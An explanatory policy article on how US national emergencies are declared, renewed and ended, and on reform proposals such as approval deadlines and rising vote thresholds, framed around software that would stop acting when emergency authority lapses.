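# Machine-enforced expiry and reversal of actions taken under emergency authority

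## How US emergency powers start, renew and end

Emergency authority is legal power that an official may use only while an emergency is in force. Most countries provide for it because legislatures can be too slow to respond to an epidemic or an attack, and most intend it to be temporary. In the United States, the limits on its duration have worked badly. The oldest national emergency still in force dates from November 1979, and the president renewed it again in November 2026.

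Machine-enforced expiry is an idea for ensuring that temporary emergency powers end when they are supposed to. A computer system that carries out government work, such as an AI system that screens payments against a sanctions list or issues permits, would lose the ability or permission to act when the legal authority behind it lapsed. A more ambitious version would also have the system reverse its earlier actions. Both versions need a date or event at which the authority ends. For US national emergencies, the rules that determine this are mostly in the National Emergencies Act of 1976.

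### What a declaration does

The Constitution gives the president no express emergency powers. Congress has granted them through individual statutes, and they become available when a president declares an emergency. In *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, Goitein (2025) counts 137 provisions that a declaration under the National Emergencies Act unlocks. Goitein works at the Brennan Center, a law institute at New York University that argues for tighter limits on these powers. Some provisions let a president shut down or take over communications facilities, freeze Americans' assets without a judge's approval, or control domestic transport. Others are minor, such as one mentioned in The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* that waives the rules on disposing of garbage at sea.

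Declaring a national emergency takes few steps. The president signs a proclamation or an executive order, sends it to Congress and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette. The president must also name the statutory powers to be used, either at once or in later orders. The Act does not define an emergency, and neither do most of the statutes whose powers a declaration makes available. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) reports that the declaration is the only precondition for nearly 100 of the provisions, and that courts often decline to review the declaration itself because they regard it as a political question.

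Most declarations rely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), passed in 1977, which lets a president who has declared an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad block transactions and freeze property. Goitein writes that presidents have used it as a general sanctions law from the start and that Congress has largely gone along. This practice can weaken the meaning of "emergency". The Miller Center's *The Evolution and Limits of Friction in Presidentially Declared Emergencies* recounts that after Barack Obama declared an emergency over Venezuela in 2015, a senior member of his staff said the United States did not really regard Venezuela as a threat to its security. Later presidents have continued that emergency, most recently by a notice of February 2026.

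Congress passed the 1976 Act to deal with old emergencies that had never been ended. According to Little's article for History.com, a special Senate committee formed in 1973 found four outdated emergencies still in effect, including one Harry Truman had declared during the Korean War. The committee also searched for powers that Congress had given away over the years. It used the only searchable database of federal law, which was at an Air Force facility in Colorado, and found more than 470 provisions. The Act, which Gerald Ford signed on 14 September 1976, ended the powers that depended on the old emergencies and set procedures for ending new emergencies.

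### Three ways for an emergency to end

The president can end an emergency at any time by proclamation. A decision to end authority before it would otherwise run out is called termination.

Under section 202(d) of the Act, an emergency also expires automatically on the anniversary of its declaration unless the president renews it. To do so, the president must publish a notice that the emergency will continue and send it to Congress within the 90 days before the anniversary. The Act doesn't limit the number of renewals or require a vote or fresh evidence for them.

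Renewing an emergency takes little, as the latest renewal of the 1979 emergency shows. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026), dated 3 November, is a little over a page long. It gives its reasons in one sentence, saying that relations with Iran "have not yet normalized" and that the two countries are still carrying out agreements dated January 1981. On that basis, the emergency continues for another year from 14 November 2026. Three more notices went to Congress with it, covering weapons of mass destruction, Nicaragua and investments in Chinese securities. Bureaucracy Times' *Two Minutes on the Floor, Four Emergencies Renewed, and a Nuclear Rulebook* (2026) reports that all four appear in the Congressional Record for a Thursday when the House sat for two minutes and the Senate for 29 seconds.

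Congress can also end an emergency by joint resolution, which both chambers must pass and the president can sign or veto like any bill. The Act speeds up the process by giving a committee 15 calendar days to report the resolution, requiring a floor vote within three days after that, and barring filibusters in the Senate. In theory, any single member can force the vote.

The Act also requires each chamber to meet every six months while an emergency lasts to consider a vote on ending it. Congress has "basically never done that", according to The Preamble. The Act sets no penalty for failing to meet, and the emergency continues anyway. With about fifty emergencies in force, each chamber would need to meet about a hundred times a year to comply fully, unless it considered several emergencies together.

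### The legislative veto and its loss

Congress originally had much more power to end an emergency. The 1976 text let the two chambers end one by concurrent resolution, which needs a simple majority in each chamber and does not go to the president. This was a legislative veto, a power of one or both chambers to cancel executive action without the president's signature. Diamond calls it the Act's primary check on the executive as Congress first conceived it.

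The Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto in an immigration case, *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Rai Chadha had come to the United States on a student visa and stayed after it ran out. An immigration judge suspended his deportation, but in 1975 the House of Representatives, acting alone under a clause in the immigration statute, cancelled the suspension. The Court held, by seven votes to two, that the House could not do this.

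The Court held that the House vote was a legislative act, whatever the statute called it, because it changed the legal rights and duties of people outside Congress, including Chadha. The Constitution requires a legislative act to pass both chambers (bicameral passage) and then go to the president for signature or veto (presentment), with a few listed exceptions that did not apply. The House vote met neither requirement. The legislative veto was therefore unconstitutional, even if it might be a convenient or sensible way to supervise officials who hold broad delegated powers.

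The legislative veto in the National Emergencies Act was easier to defend than the one in *Chadha* because it required both chambers, but it still bypassed presentment to the president. Two weeks after *Chadha*, the Court affirmed lower-court rulings against two-chamber vetoes as well, which left little argument for the Act's version. Congress amended the Act in 1985, and the main change was to replace the concurrent resolution with a joint resolution, which must go to the president.

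The change in wording was small, but it made ending an emergency over the president's objection much harder. Before 1983, Congress could do so with simple majorities, or 218 votes in a full House and 51 in a full Senate. Since 1985, the president can veto the resolution, and an override takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators. A president who wants to keep an emergency therefore needs the support of only 34 senators or 146 representatives.

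Congress responded to *Chadha* by removing the veto provisions, as a post on Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation* blog, points out. It could have taken back some of the powers it had delegated on the understanding that it could veto their use, but it left them in place. The result is a disapproval rule, under which authority continues unless the legislature votes to end it. Several reform bills would replace this with an approval rule, under which authority ends unless the legislature votes to keep it.

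### The votes Congress has taken

Congress passed no termination resolution for more than three decades after the amendment. The first came in 2019, after Donald Trump declared a border emergency that February. Congress had given him less money than he requested for a wall on the Mexican border, and he declared the emergency in order to use military construction funds. The House voted 245 to 182 to end it, and the Senate voted 59 to 41. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House vote to override, 248 to 181, fell 38 votes short. Congress passed a second resolution that September, by 54 to 41 in the Senate and 236 to 174 in the House. Trump vetoed it in October, and the override failed in the Senate. Under the 1976 text, the votes to pass either resolution would have been enough to end the emergency.

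The only success came in 2023, when Congress ended the Covid-19 emergency that Trump had declared in March 2020. The House passed a termination resolution by 229 to 197, the Senate passed it by 68 to 23, and Joe Biden signed it on 10 April. This is weak evidence that joint resolutions work as a check on presidents, because Biden had already announced that he would let the emergency end on 11 May, about a month later.

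The votes of 2025 and 2026 mostly concerned tariffs that Trump had imposed under IEEPA. In April 2025 the Senate voted 51 to 48 to end the emergency behind the tariffs on Canada. At the end of October it voted on three successive days to end the emergencies behind the tariffs on Brazil, on Canada again, and on most of the rest of the world. An earlier Senate attempt to end the national energy emergency had failed. In the House, the fast track worked only if the majority allowed it. House leaders blocked every attempt in 2025, Goitein reports, through rules under which days did not count toward the Act's deadlines. That block expired early in 2026, and in February the House voted 219 to 211 to end the Canada emergency. None of these resolutions became law.

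The Supreme Court did more than Congress to end the tariffs. In February 2026 it held that IEEPA did not authorize them, and on 20 February Trump issued an order ending them. Yet on 24 March he renewed for another year the trade-deficit emergency he had used to justify the worldwide tariffs. An emergency can evidently stay in force after a court rules out a power claimed under it. A system that checked only whether the emergency was in force would still have allowed the duties to be collected in April. It would need an authority record, an official machine-readable statement of which powers are in force, for whom and until when, that tracked individual powers as well as the emergency's renewal dates.

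### How many emergencies are in force

The best-known public list of declared emergencies comes from the Brennan Center, a private institute. The center finished a two-year study of emergency law in December 2018, published a catalogue of the statutory powers and a list of declarations, and has updated both since. The June 2026 version of the list, *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, has 91 entries, each with a note on its status. The entries are grouped by status below.

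| Status in June 2026 | Declarations |
|---|---|
| President renewed it within the past year | 44 |
| Less than a year old | 3 |
| President ended it | 32 |
| Congress ended it | 1 |
| Expired for want of renewal | 1 |
| No ending and no current renewal on the list | 10 |

That makes 47 emergencies clearly in force. Twelve of them were more than 20 years old. The oldest is the Iranian hostage emergency, declared on 14 November 1979. The president renewed it and three others of the 47 in early November 2026. Two of those three, over Nicaragua and Chinese securities, date only from 2018 and 2020.

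Presidents have ended 32 emergencies, but fewer than that really closed, because some of the endings moved old powers into a new declaration. In 1994, Bill Clinton replaced George H. W. Bush's 1990 emergency over chemical and biological weapons with a broader emergency over weapons of mass destruction that remains in effect.

The one expiry on record is stranger. In June 2000 Clinton had declared an emergency to protect Russian government property connected with the sale of uranium from dismantled warheads. It expired on 21 June 2013, exactly as section 202(d) provides. But Obama had declared a new emergency a year earlier, and the Brennan Center notes that this one had the practical effect of protecting the same property. So the clearest case of automatic expiry in almost fifty years of the Act cut off nothing. (The list also describes a second emergency over Iran, declared in 1995, as having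 "technically lapsed" for two months in 2018. That reading depends on how one counts the year.)

The ten doubtful entries matter because lawyers who have maintained the list for years cannot classify them all as active or expired, and software that relied on the same public notices would have the same trouble. Four carry a remark that nobody appears to have formally terminated or continued the emergency, including the H1N1 influenza emergency of 2009 and a 2020 emergency over foreign equipment in the electricity grid. On a plain reading of the Act, each of these four expired on its first anniversary because no notice continued it, and no official had to announce the expiry. The other six show neither an ending nor a renewal. At least one modified an earlier order, so a renewal of that order may arguably cover it. Three are the February 2025 declarations behind the tariffs on Canada, Mexico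 and China, which the president was still amending after their first anniversary.

This is also why published totals disagree. The Preamble counted 48 active emergencies in August 2025, while Notice & Comment gives 54. The list has also changed since June. In late August 2026 Trump declared another emergency over grid equipment, tied to 24 embargoed nations, according to Powell (2026), in *Donald Trump Issues Order on 24 Nations, Trump Declares A National Emergency*. It covers much the same subject as the 2020 declaration, and the Act does not prevent a president from redeclaring an emergency that he or a predecessor allowed to lapse. About fifty is a fair figure for November 2026, and a more precise count would require settling the doubtful cases one by one.

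### Expiry, termination and reversal

The 2019 border emergency illustrates the difference between renewal, expiry, termination and reversal. Trump renewed it by notice on 15 January 2021, five days before he left office. Without that notice, it would have expired automatically on its anniversary a month later. Biden terminated it by proclamation on 20 January, after which officials could not use it to divert more money to the wall. The sections already built remained, and the money already spent was gone. The proclamation had to deal separately with the diverted funds that were left, and its title names both the termination of the emergency and the redirection of money. Reversal means undoing the effects of actions already taken, such as by recovering funds or taking down a fence. The Act does not require this, and its savings clause keeps actions taken under an emergency valid after the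 emergency ends.

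## The case for short deadlines that only Congress can extend

Supporters of short deadlines want an emergency to end if Congress does nothing. Today it continues unless Congress votes to end it, so a crowded calendar or a reluctant committee chair helps the president. Under their proposals, a declaration would take effect at once and expire after three days to two months, depending on the plan, unless both chambers had voted to continue it.

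The argument for short deadlines starts from the reason for having emergency powers. *Restoring Congressional Oversight Over Emergency Powers* (Goitein, 2024) compares these powers to an advance medical directive. Congress guesses beforehand what a president might need in a crisis that moves too fast for legislation. That reason applies only until Congress has had time to assemble and vote. Congress can then decide for itself whether the president still needs the powers, and it can deal with a problem that lasts for years through ordinary law.

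This view has support across the political spectrum. The Brennan Center published its latest version of the proposal in October 2026. Somin (2026), a libertarian law professor at George Mason University, endorsed it in *New Brennan Center Report on Curbing Executive Power*, while placing the center "well to the left of me". Canaparo (2022), of the conservative Heritage Foundation, told a House subcommittee in *Examining Potential Reforms of Emergency Powers* that a 30-day approval bill would improve on current law, though he wanted Congress to go further.

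Goitein concedes that most presidents have used these powers with restraint. Outside sanctions, they have usually ended emergencies once the threat passed, and they have left nearly 70 percent of the available powers unused. She argues for a deadline because the law does not require this restraint, and the 2019 border emergency showed what a president could do without it.

### The proposals compared

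The main proposals differ in how long a president may act alone, how long each approval lasts, and whether they cover sanctions under IEEPA.

| Proposal | First period | Each renewal | Treatment of IEEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| REPUBLIC Act (2021 version) | 72 hours | 90 days | Exempt |
| Somin and Braver (2026) | 10 to 14 days | New legislation | 30 or 60 days |
| Cato Institute handbook (2022) | 20 days or similar | One year | 90 days, then yearly approval |
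| National Emergencies Reform Act (2025) | 20 days of session | One year, with a five-year cap | Exempt |
| Brennan Center (2026) | 30 days | One year | Separate reform |
| ARTICLE ONE Act (2026) | 30 calendar days | One year | Exempt in earlier versions |

Senators Rand Paul and Ron Wyden wrote the shortest deadline into their REPUBLIC Act. Reason's *Rand Paul, Ron Wyden Want To End Endless National Emergencies* covers the version they reintroduced in early 2021. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, noted a 2019 House bill by Tom Reed that allowed 60 days, the longest deadline.

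The newest plan comes from Somin and Joshua Braver of the University of Wisconsin, and Somin published it on 20 November in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (2026). Their deadline would be 10 to 14 days, depending on whether Congress is in session, according to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026). They would also let courts decide whether a sanctions order really responds to an "unusual and extraordinary threat". They do not expect deadlines to be enough, and they call for new legislation together with strict judicial review in the abstract of a longer chapter, which appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026).

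The exemption for IEEPA matters more in practice than the choice between 10 days and 30. By May 2024 presidents had declared 79 emergencies under the National Emergencies Act, and Goitein counted 72 whose sole or main purpose was economic sanctions. An approval rule that exempted those would have applied to seven declarations in 46 years. It probably would not have covered the 2025 tariff emergencies either, since they rested on IEEPA. The U.S. House of Representatives' *National Emergencies Reform Act of 2025* (2025), which Steve Cohen of Tennessee sponsored, narrows its exemption slightly by removing it for the whole emergency if a president adds an unrelated emergency power to a sanctions declaration.

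The usual reason for exempting sanctions emergencies, the largest category, is that Congress would otherwise have to hold dozens of fast-track votes on sanctions that hardly anyone opposes, according to the Cato Institute handbook. The handbook's alternative is a plan by Andrew Boyle of the Brennan Center. New sanctions emergencies would run for 90 days before needing approval, and Congress would then vote once a year on all continuing programs as a package. Members could offer amendments only to remove a program from the package, which would take a simple majority. Exempting sanctions leaves a serious gap in machine-enforced expiry, because screening payments against a sanctions list is among the easiest emergency functions for software to carry out.

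### Approval rules, disapproval rules and the veto

The Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, compares disapproval rules, such as the present one, with approval rules in *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026). A resolution under either rule goes to the president, who will usually veto one that disapproves of his own action and sign one that approves it.

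Today 34 senators can keep an emergency in force, even if the other 66 and the entire House want it to end. Under an approval rule, if every seat votes, continuing the emergency takes 218 representatives and either 51 senators or 50 senators and the vice president's tie-breaking vote. If either majority is missing, the emergency ends. The smallest group in Congress that can keep an emergency in force grows from 34 members to 268, out of 535.

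In April 2025, 51 senators voted to end the emergency behind the tariffs on Canada, but it continued because House leaders blocked a vote. If a rule requiring Congress to approve extensions had covered IEEPA, and the same senators had voted against continuing the emergency, the Senate's refusal alone would have been enough to end it.

An approval rule lets Congress end an emergency by simple majority only when the authority comes up for renewal. If Congress approves an emergency for a year and changes its mind after two months, it has to pass a resolution that the president can veto, and it again needs two-thirds of each chamber to override him. The length of each renewal therefore matters as much as the length of the first period. Paul and Wyden's 90-day renewals would give Congress about four chances a year to end an emergency this way, compared with one under the one-year renewals in most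 other plans.

Congress can also combine the two rules. In the designs that the Congressional Research Service describes, the executive must wait through a review period in which Congress may disapprove the action, but Congress can let it start at once by approving it early. Some statutes allow one amendment that turns a disapproval resolution into an approval, or the reverse. These designs suit actions that can wait. Cohen's bill combines the rules in a way that fits emergencies better. It requires approval at the deadline and gives resolutions to end the emergency a fast track at any other time, though the president could still veto those resolutions.

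### Expedited procedure

Neither rule works well if Congress cannot get to a vote, so statutes of this kind usually include fast-track procedures. These commonly fix the text of the resolution, limit its time in committee, guarantee that it can reach the floor, and restrict debate and amendments. The second chamber can often take up the first chamber's resolution without starting again in committee.

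The U.S. House of Representatives' *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026) has all of these. Any member may introduce an approval resolution. A committee has 10 calendar days to report it and then loses control of it. The Senate may spend up to four hours debating whether to take up the resolution and 10 hours debating the resolution itself. The House may debate it for up to two hours. The Senate provisions override the chamber's usual requirement of 60 votes to end debate. Without them, 41 senators could end any emergency by blocking a vote on its approval. Under an approval rule, the president would therefore depend on the fast track, which mainly serves the president's opponents under the present disapproval rule.

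The bill also requires Congress to approve individual powers, not just the emergency. Each resolution must list the statutory provisions it approves, and members may move to strike one or to add another that the president has invoked. Congress could, for example, accept an emergency over a cyberattack but refuse the power to take over communications networks. Such a resolution would come close to an authority record because, unlike a bare renewal notice, it would name the powers in force and begin the period after which they expire.

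Each chamber can change its own rules at any time, including fast-track rules, and House leaders exploited this weakness in 2025. The bills expressly acknowledge this power because the Constitution grants it. Under an approval rule with a deadline in calendar days, leaders who blocked the vote would end the emergency, so the tactic would no longer protect the president. Cohen's bill is more exposed because it counts 20 session days in the Senate and 20 legislative days in the House. Those periods can last well over a month, and longer over a summer recess, and the House has some control over how fast its legislative days pass. A computer system could calculate the thirtieth calendar day in advance, but not the twentieth legislative day.

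### What the president may do in the meantime

A statute can give the executive full authority, partial authority or none while Congress deliberates. Most statutes that require an agency to report a plan and then wait give it no authority until the waiting period ends. As an example of partial authority, the Congressional Research Service cites the budget law that lets a president who has asked Congress to cancel spending withhold the money, in some circumstances, while Congress considers the request.

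Under both Cohen's bill and the ARTICLE ONE Act, a president could use every power named in the declaration from the first day, and all of them would lapse together on the last day. The length of the first period therefore limits how much a president can do without a vote. In 30 days an administration can sign contracts, move funds and freeze accounts. It can do much less in 72 hours, which is a reason to prefer the REPUBLIC Act's deadline for powers whose effects are hard to reverse.

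Under both bills, when an emergency ended, money that officials had moved but not yet committed would return to its original purpose, and contracts made under the emergency powers would terminate. The current Act requires neither. However, the ARTICLE ONE Act has a savings clause that protects legal actions already taken, along with rights and penalties that arose before the end date. It would therefore reverse only uncommitted transfers and the unperformed part of contracts, and leave most completed actions in place.

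### Why the design survives *Chadha*

Under *Chadha*, Congress cannot change legal rights without a vote of both chambers and presentment to the president. A joint resolution of approval meets both conditions. If no resolution passes, the emergency ends because the statute that granted the power set a time limit, and Congress enacted that statute in the ordinary way. Sunset clauses, which end a delegated power on a set date, work the same way, and the Congressional Research Service lists them among the tools still open to Congress. Canaparo likewise writes that Congress decides whether a president has any emergency authority, how much, and for how long.

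One objection, which no court has settled, comes from the debate over the REINS Act, a repeatedly introduced bill that would require a joint resolution of approval for major agency regulations. Ronald Levin, a law professor, argues that one chamber could defeat a regulation by withholding its consent, which would make the procedure a one-house veto in effect. Defenders reply that Congress would be withdrawing agencies' power to issue major regulations and letting them propose regulations instead. The Congressional Research Service says the answer may depend on whether Congress is reviewing a proposal or a rule that already has legal force. It warns that an approval procedure looks more like a veto if Congress adds it to an existing power without withdrawing that power.

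A declared emergency has legal force from its first day, so the time-limit argument fits it better than the reply about proposals does. The ARTICLE ONE Act expressly withdraws a power after 30 days without approval, providing that it "may not be exercised" after that. No chamber has to vote against anything, whereas in *Chadha* a House vote reversed a decision already made in one man's favor. Courts will probably uphold the design for that reason. However, the bill also provides that an approval does not count as a grant or modification of emergency authority, presumably to stop presidents from citing a vote as proof that Congress accepted a broad reading of a power. A challenger could cite this clause to argue that the authority was there all along and that Congress was merely vetoing its use.

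### If Congress cannot meet

Supporters first cite history to answer the objection that a disaster grave enough to need emergency powers might also stop Congress from voting. Congress declared war on Japan the day after Pearl Harbor. Canaparo also cites its authorization of force after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He says this took 14 days, but Congress passed the measure three days after the attacks and the president signed it four days later. Paul and Wyden say that Congress should have no problem convening within three days in a true emergency.

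These examples show that Congress can act quickly when nearly everyone agrees and the Capitol is usable. The ARTICLE ONE Act has two provisions for other cases. If an attack or another emergency makes it physically impossible for Congress to convene, the 30 days start on the first day it does meet. If Congress is in recess, its majority leaders can recall it with the minority leaders' agreement. A minority leader who wanted the emergency to lapse could refuse, but the president has a constitutional power to call Congress back on "extraordinary Occasions". Under the first provision, however, if Congress could not meet for six months, the president would hold full emergency authority for all six and for 30 days more. No one would know the expiry date at the outset, so a system built to stop on day 30 would need official notice that the 30 days had not begun.

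Very short deadlines also need a faster procedure than the current bills provide. Under the ARTICLE ONE Act, a committee can hold a resolution for 10 days, and no one can force the House to take it up until the third legislative day after that. The president then has 10 days, not counting Sundays, to sign. These steps fit into 30 days with little to spare. They would not fit into Somin and Braver's 10 to 14 days, let alone 72 hours, unless Congress moved faster than the rules require.

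The Congressional Research Service warns that Congress might favor continuing an emergency but miss the deadline because of other business. No procedure removes this risk entirely. Supporters of short deadlines accept it because they would rather see a justified emergency lapse by accident than an unjustified one continue by default, and because Congress can still pass an ordinary law afterwards.

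### If Congress approves by habit

The opposite worry is that Congress will meet on time and approve everything. Canaparo supports approval rules but calls procedural limits second best for this reason. He argues that members tend to like emergencies declared by a president of their own party, so Congress will exercise real oversight only when the opposing party controls it. Congress is also bad at binding later Congresses to carry out oversight. Goitein found that before 2019, members had introduced only one resolution to end an emergency, although the Act had required a review every six months since 1976.

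That record supports the approval rule in one respect. Congress failed mostly by not acting, and under an approval rule an emergency ends if Congress does nothing. The rule would not stop a majority from voting yes each year without much thought. Boyle's package vote could make that more likely, since a vote against the package would be a vote to end every sanctions program at once. He replies that members could remove single programs by amendment, but this safeguard works only if they use it.

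Several bills therefore add a final limit that routine approval cannot extend. Cohen's bill ends every emergency it covers after five years and bars a new one based on substantially the same circumstances. Canaparo prefers two years, a figure he takes from the constitutional clause that forbids Congress to fund the army for longer than that at a time, even during an invasion. The ARTICLE ONE Act has no such cap. Under that bill, if Congress refuses approval, the president may not declare another emergency over the same circumstances for the rest of that president's term, but a successor could. Canaparo would go further and have presidents ask Congress for most emergency powers case by case. Others would keep the yearly vote and raise the majority needed each time.

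### The bills after the November 2026 elections

None of these bills has become law. Senator Mike Lee of Utah introduced the ARTICLE ONE Act in 2019, and *Bill Would Require Congressional Approval of "National Emergencies"* (Aftergood, 2019) described it as inverting current law. A Senate committee approved it that year. In December 2021 the House passed the Protecting Our Democracy Act, a wider package that included a 20-day version of the rule, and in 2024 committees of both chambers approved similar bills by large margins.

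At least three such bills have been introduced in the House in the current Congress. Andy Biggs of Arizona introduced *H.R. 125* (2025), which has a 30-day limit, on the first day of the session, and Cohen introduced another in June 2025. On 20 August 2026, Cohen and Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, introduced the ARTICLE ONE Act. To justify it, Roy cited the long use of emergency authority during Covid-19 and Cohen cited the Carter-era emergency still in effect, according to the Office of Rep. Chip Roy's *Rep. Roy & Rep. Cohen Introduce Bipartisan ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026). Protect Democracy's *Presidential emergency powers, explained* lists Lee and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, as the Senate sponsors.

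Supporters must reintroduce any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Somin's article urges Congress to use the opportunity. The new majorities could pass an approval rule, but the sitting president, whose power it would limit, can veto it. To override his veto, Congress would need the same two-thirds majorities that it now needs to end a single emergency.

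## The case for rising vote thresholds at each renewal

If Congress had to approve each renewal by simple majority, a president whose party controlled both chambers could keep an emergency going for years on that party's votes alone. A supermajority escalator, a rule that requires a larger share of votes at each successive renewal, would prevent this. The president would need votes from the other party within a few months, and eventually from most of its members. In a Senate divided 53 to 47, a president with all 53 of his party's votes would need 7 more at 60 percent, 17 more at 70 percent and 27 more at 80 percent.

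Ackerman (2004), in *The Emergency Constitution*, proposed the best-known version of rising thresholds, and he expanded the argument in a 2006 book, *Before the Next Attack*. He expected terrorist attacks like those of 11 September 2001 to recur, and he feared that politicians would respond to each one with permanent restrictions on liberty. His plan would give the government extra powers for a short time, mainly the power to detain suspects without the evidence that criminal law requires. Keeping those powers would take a larger vote at each renewal. A president could declare this kind of emergency only after an actual attack. Ackerman left open whether rising thresholds would also suit a war.

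### The schedule and its arithmetic

Under Ackerman's schedule, the executive may act alone for one week if the legislature is in session, and for two weeks at most if it is not. The emergency then expires unless a majority of the legislature approves it, and that approval lasts two or three months. The next renewal needs 60 percent, the one after it needs 70 percent, and every later one needs 80 percent. Each renewal lasts two months. The table applies these percentages to a full House and Senate, leaving out the vice president's tie-breaking vote.

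| Vote | Share needed | Votes to renew (House, Senate) | Votes to block (House, Senate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Majority | 218, 51 | 218, 50 |
| Second | 60 percent | 261, 60 | 175, 41 |
| Third | 70 percent | 305, 70 | 131, 31 |
| Fourth and later | 80 percent | 348, 80 | 88, 21 |

A large enough minority in either chamber can block a renewal. Under present law, 34 senators can keep an emergency in force. With rising thresholds, 21 could end one from the fourth vote onward, even if everyone else wanted to keep it. The third vote already requires more than the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override a veto or propose a constitutional amendment.

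These figures assume full attendance. If the rule required a share of all members, an absence would in effect count as a vote to end the emergency, whereas if it required a share of votes cast, opponents would have to attend for their opposition to count. The plan would also need a fast-track procedure in the Senate, because without one even the first vote would in practice need the support of 60 senators.

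Under Ackerman's schedule, a House vote of 290 to 145 would be enough for the second renewal but not the third. He adds a rule to stop presidents from escaping the schedule by declaring a new emergency. After an emergency expires, the share needed to approve another falls as slowly as it rose. If the old emergency had reached the 80 percent step, a new one would need 80 percent at first, 70 percent after two months, 60 percent after four and a simple majority after six. Software that tracked an emergency would therefore need its history as well as the latest vote.

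### Why the share should rise

Ackerman worries most that repeated approval by a bare majority makes an emergency seem normal. A vote every two months forces a public debate about whether the country still needs the powers, but a majority can get used to renewing them. He argues that as the required share approaches 80 percent, everyone can see that such broad support will not last in a divided society without repeated, devastating attacks.

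He also argues that the harm to detainees grows with time, because six months in detention disrupts a life far more than a week does. His plan weakens this argument by separately limiting each person's detention without normal evidence to 45 or 60 days, so a long emergency would mainly mean more detainees rather than longer detentions.

His remaining reasons concern politicians' incentives. A governing party can campaign on an emergency by telling voters to rally round, but it cannot easily pose as the country's savior if the emergency depends on opposition votes. A president who will soon need 70 and then 80 percent has reason to use the powers sparingly, since each abuse may lose him support. The schedule also gives cautious legislators a way to withdraw their support. They can vote yes just after the attack, when a majority would carry the measure anyway, and later vote no, saying that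 they backed the emergency twice and that it has served its purpose.

Ackerman offers some evidence that enough legislators would take this option. The American Civil Liberties Union scored House members on 15 votes in the 2001–2002 Congress, including the vote on the USA PATRIOT Act, the security law that passed by overwhelming margins after the September 11 attacks. By his count, 176 representatives sided with the organization on 60 percent of the votes, one more than needed to block renewal at the second vote under his schedule, and 115 did so on 80 percent, well over the 88 needed to block renewal at the fourth. In the Senate, 44 members sided with it on at least three of five votes. The comparison is loose, because these scores measure general sympathy for civil liberties, and members may behave differently when deciding whether to end an emergency after an attack.

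Ackerman acknowledges that a rising threshold gives the president a stronger motive to hide the detention of innocent people, because the news does him more damage if he needs opposition votes. Ackerman would therefore give the opposition most of the seats on the committees that oversee the emergency. The majority would pick each chair from three opposition nominees. The executive would have to hand over all documents immediately, and the committees would report to the whole legislature before each vote. In the United States, the party that did not hold the presidency would count as the opposition, even if it controlled Congress.

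Ackerman also wants a single vote on all the powers together, whereas the ARTICLE ONE Act would let members strike out individual powers. David Cole, another law professor, objected that different powers may need different time limits. In *This Is Not a War*, a reply to his critics later the same year, Ackerman (2004) answered that separate votes would blur responsibility and help agencies hold on to particular powers for too long.

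### One emergency with two outcomes

Suppose terrorists attack an American city on 1 March, while Congress is in session, and the president declares an emergency the same day. Congress approves it on 8 March for two months. The table gives imagined counts of yes votes in two versions of what happens next.

| Date | Needed (House, Senate) | Danger passes and support fades | Danger continues and a minority holds out |
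|---|---|---|---|
| 8 March | 218, 51 | 420, 96 | 410, 90 |
| 8 May | 261, 60 | 350, 80 | 345, 75 |
| 8 July | 305, 70 | 310, 72 | 330, 69 (expires) |
| 8 September | 348, 80 | 290, 66 (expires) | |

In the first version, police arrest the attackers by June and no further attack comes. Fewer members vote to renew the emergency each time. It expires on 8 September, although two-thirds of the House and 66 senators still want to extend it. A simple-majority rule would have let it continue. Ackerman hopes for this outcome and predicts that his schedule would end emergencies within six to eight months "except in the most awful circumstances".

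In the second version, the attackers are still free, and in June investigators find plans for another attack. Members of Congress know this from the oversight committees, but 31 senators refuse to renew the emergency, some on principle and others because they want the president to drop an unrelated bill. The emergency expires on 8 July, one vote short in the Senate. The government can still arrest people on ordinary evidence, but it can no longer detain anyone on weaker suspicion. If the attackers struck again in August, a new emergency would need 70 percent of the vote, though Congress would probably reach that after a second attack.

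A minority may refuse to vote for renewal either because the danger has passed or because it sees an advantage in refusing. Under the schedule of rising thresholds, only the number of yes votes counts, so the result is the same in either case.

### South Africa's section 37 and other constitutions

The closest rule in force is section 37 of South Africa's 1996 constitution, written after a long state of emergency under apartheid. A declaration lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, which it can do for up to three months at a time. The first extension needs a majority, and each later one needs "at least 60 per cent of the members". Ackerman called this the first supermajority escalator in any constitution.

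No emergency appears to have reached the 60 percent vote. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the government declared a national state of disaster under the Disaster Management Act instead of using section 37. That Act lets a minister extend a state of disaster a month at a time without a vote in parliament, and this one lasted from March 2020 to April 2022. South Africa therefore offers no real evidence on whether rising thresholds end emergencies, but its experience suggests that a government may avoid them if another law offers enough power on easier terms.

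Ackerman saw the same danger in the United States, where presidents can draw on many other statutes. He wanted Congress to cut back those laws until they gave the president significantly less power than the new emergency regime would. Otherwise, he wrote, presidents would not bother to ask for a state of emergency even after a massive attack.

In his survey of other countries, he found no second escalator but several other ways to limit renewals. The rules below are as he reported them in 2004, and some have changed since.

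| Country | First period | Renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | Up to 90 days | Once, for 60 days, by a majority of the lower house |
| Portugal | Up to 15 days | Up to 15 days each time |
| Chile (state of siege) | Up to 90 days | Up to 90 days, by Congress at the president's request |
| Turkey | Up to six months | Up to four months each time |
| Israel | Up to one year | Any number of times, by simple majority |
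| Canada (threats to public order) | 30 days | Every 30 days, by Parliament |

Israel is the best evidence for Ackerman's view that simple-majority votes are too weak. When he wrote, the country had been in an official state of emergency since its creation. He considers Poland's rule too strict because an emergency must end after one renewal, whatever the circumstances, and he thinks such a gap between law and reality invites officials to break the law. The same objection applies to the five-year cap in Cohen's bill. An 80 percent threshold still lets an overwhelming majority respond if the danger persists.

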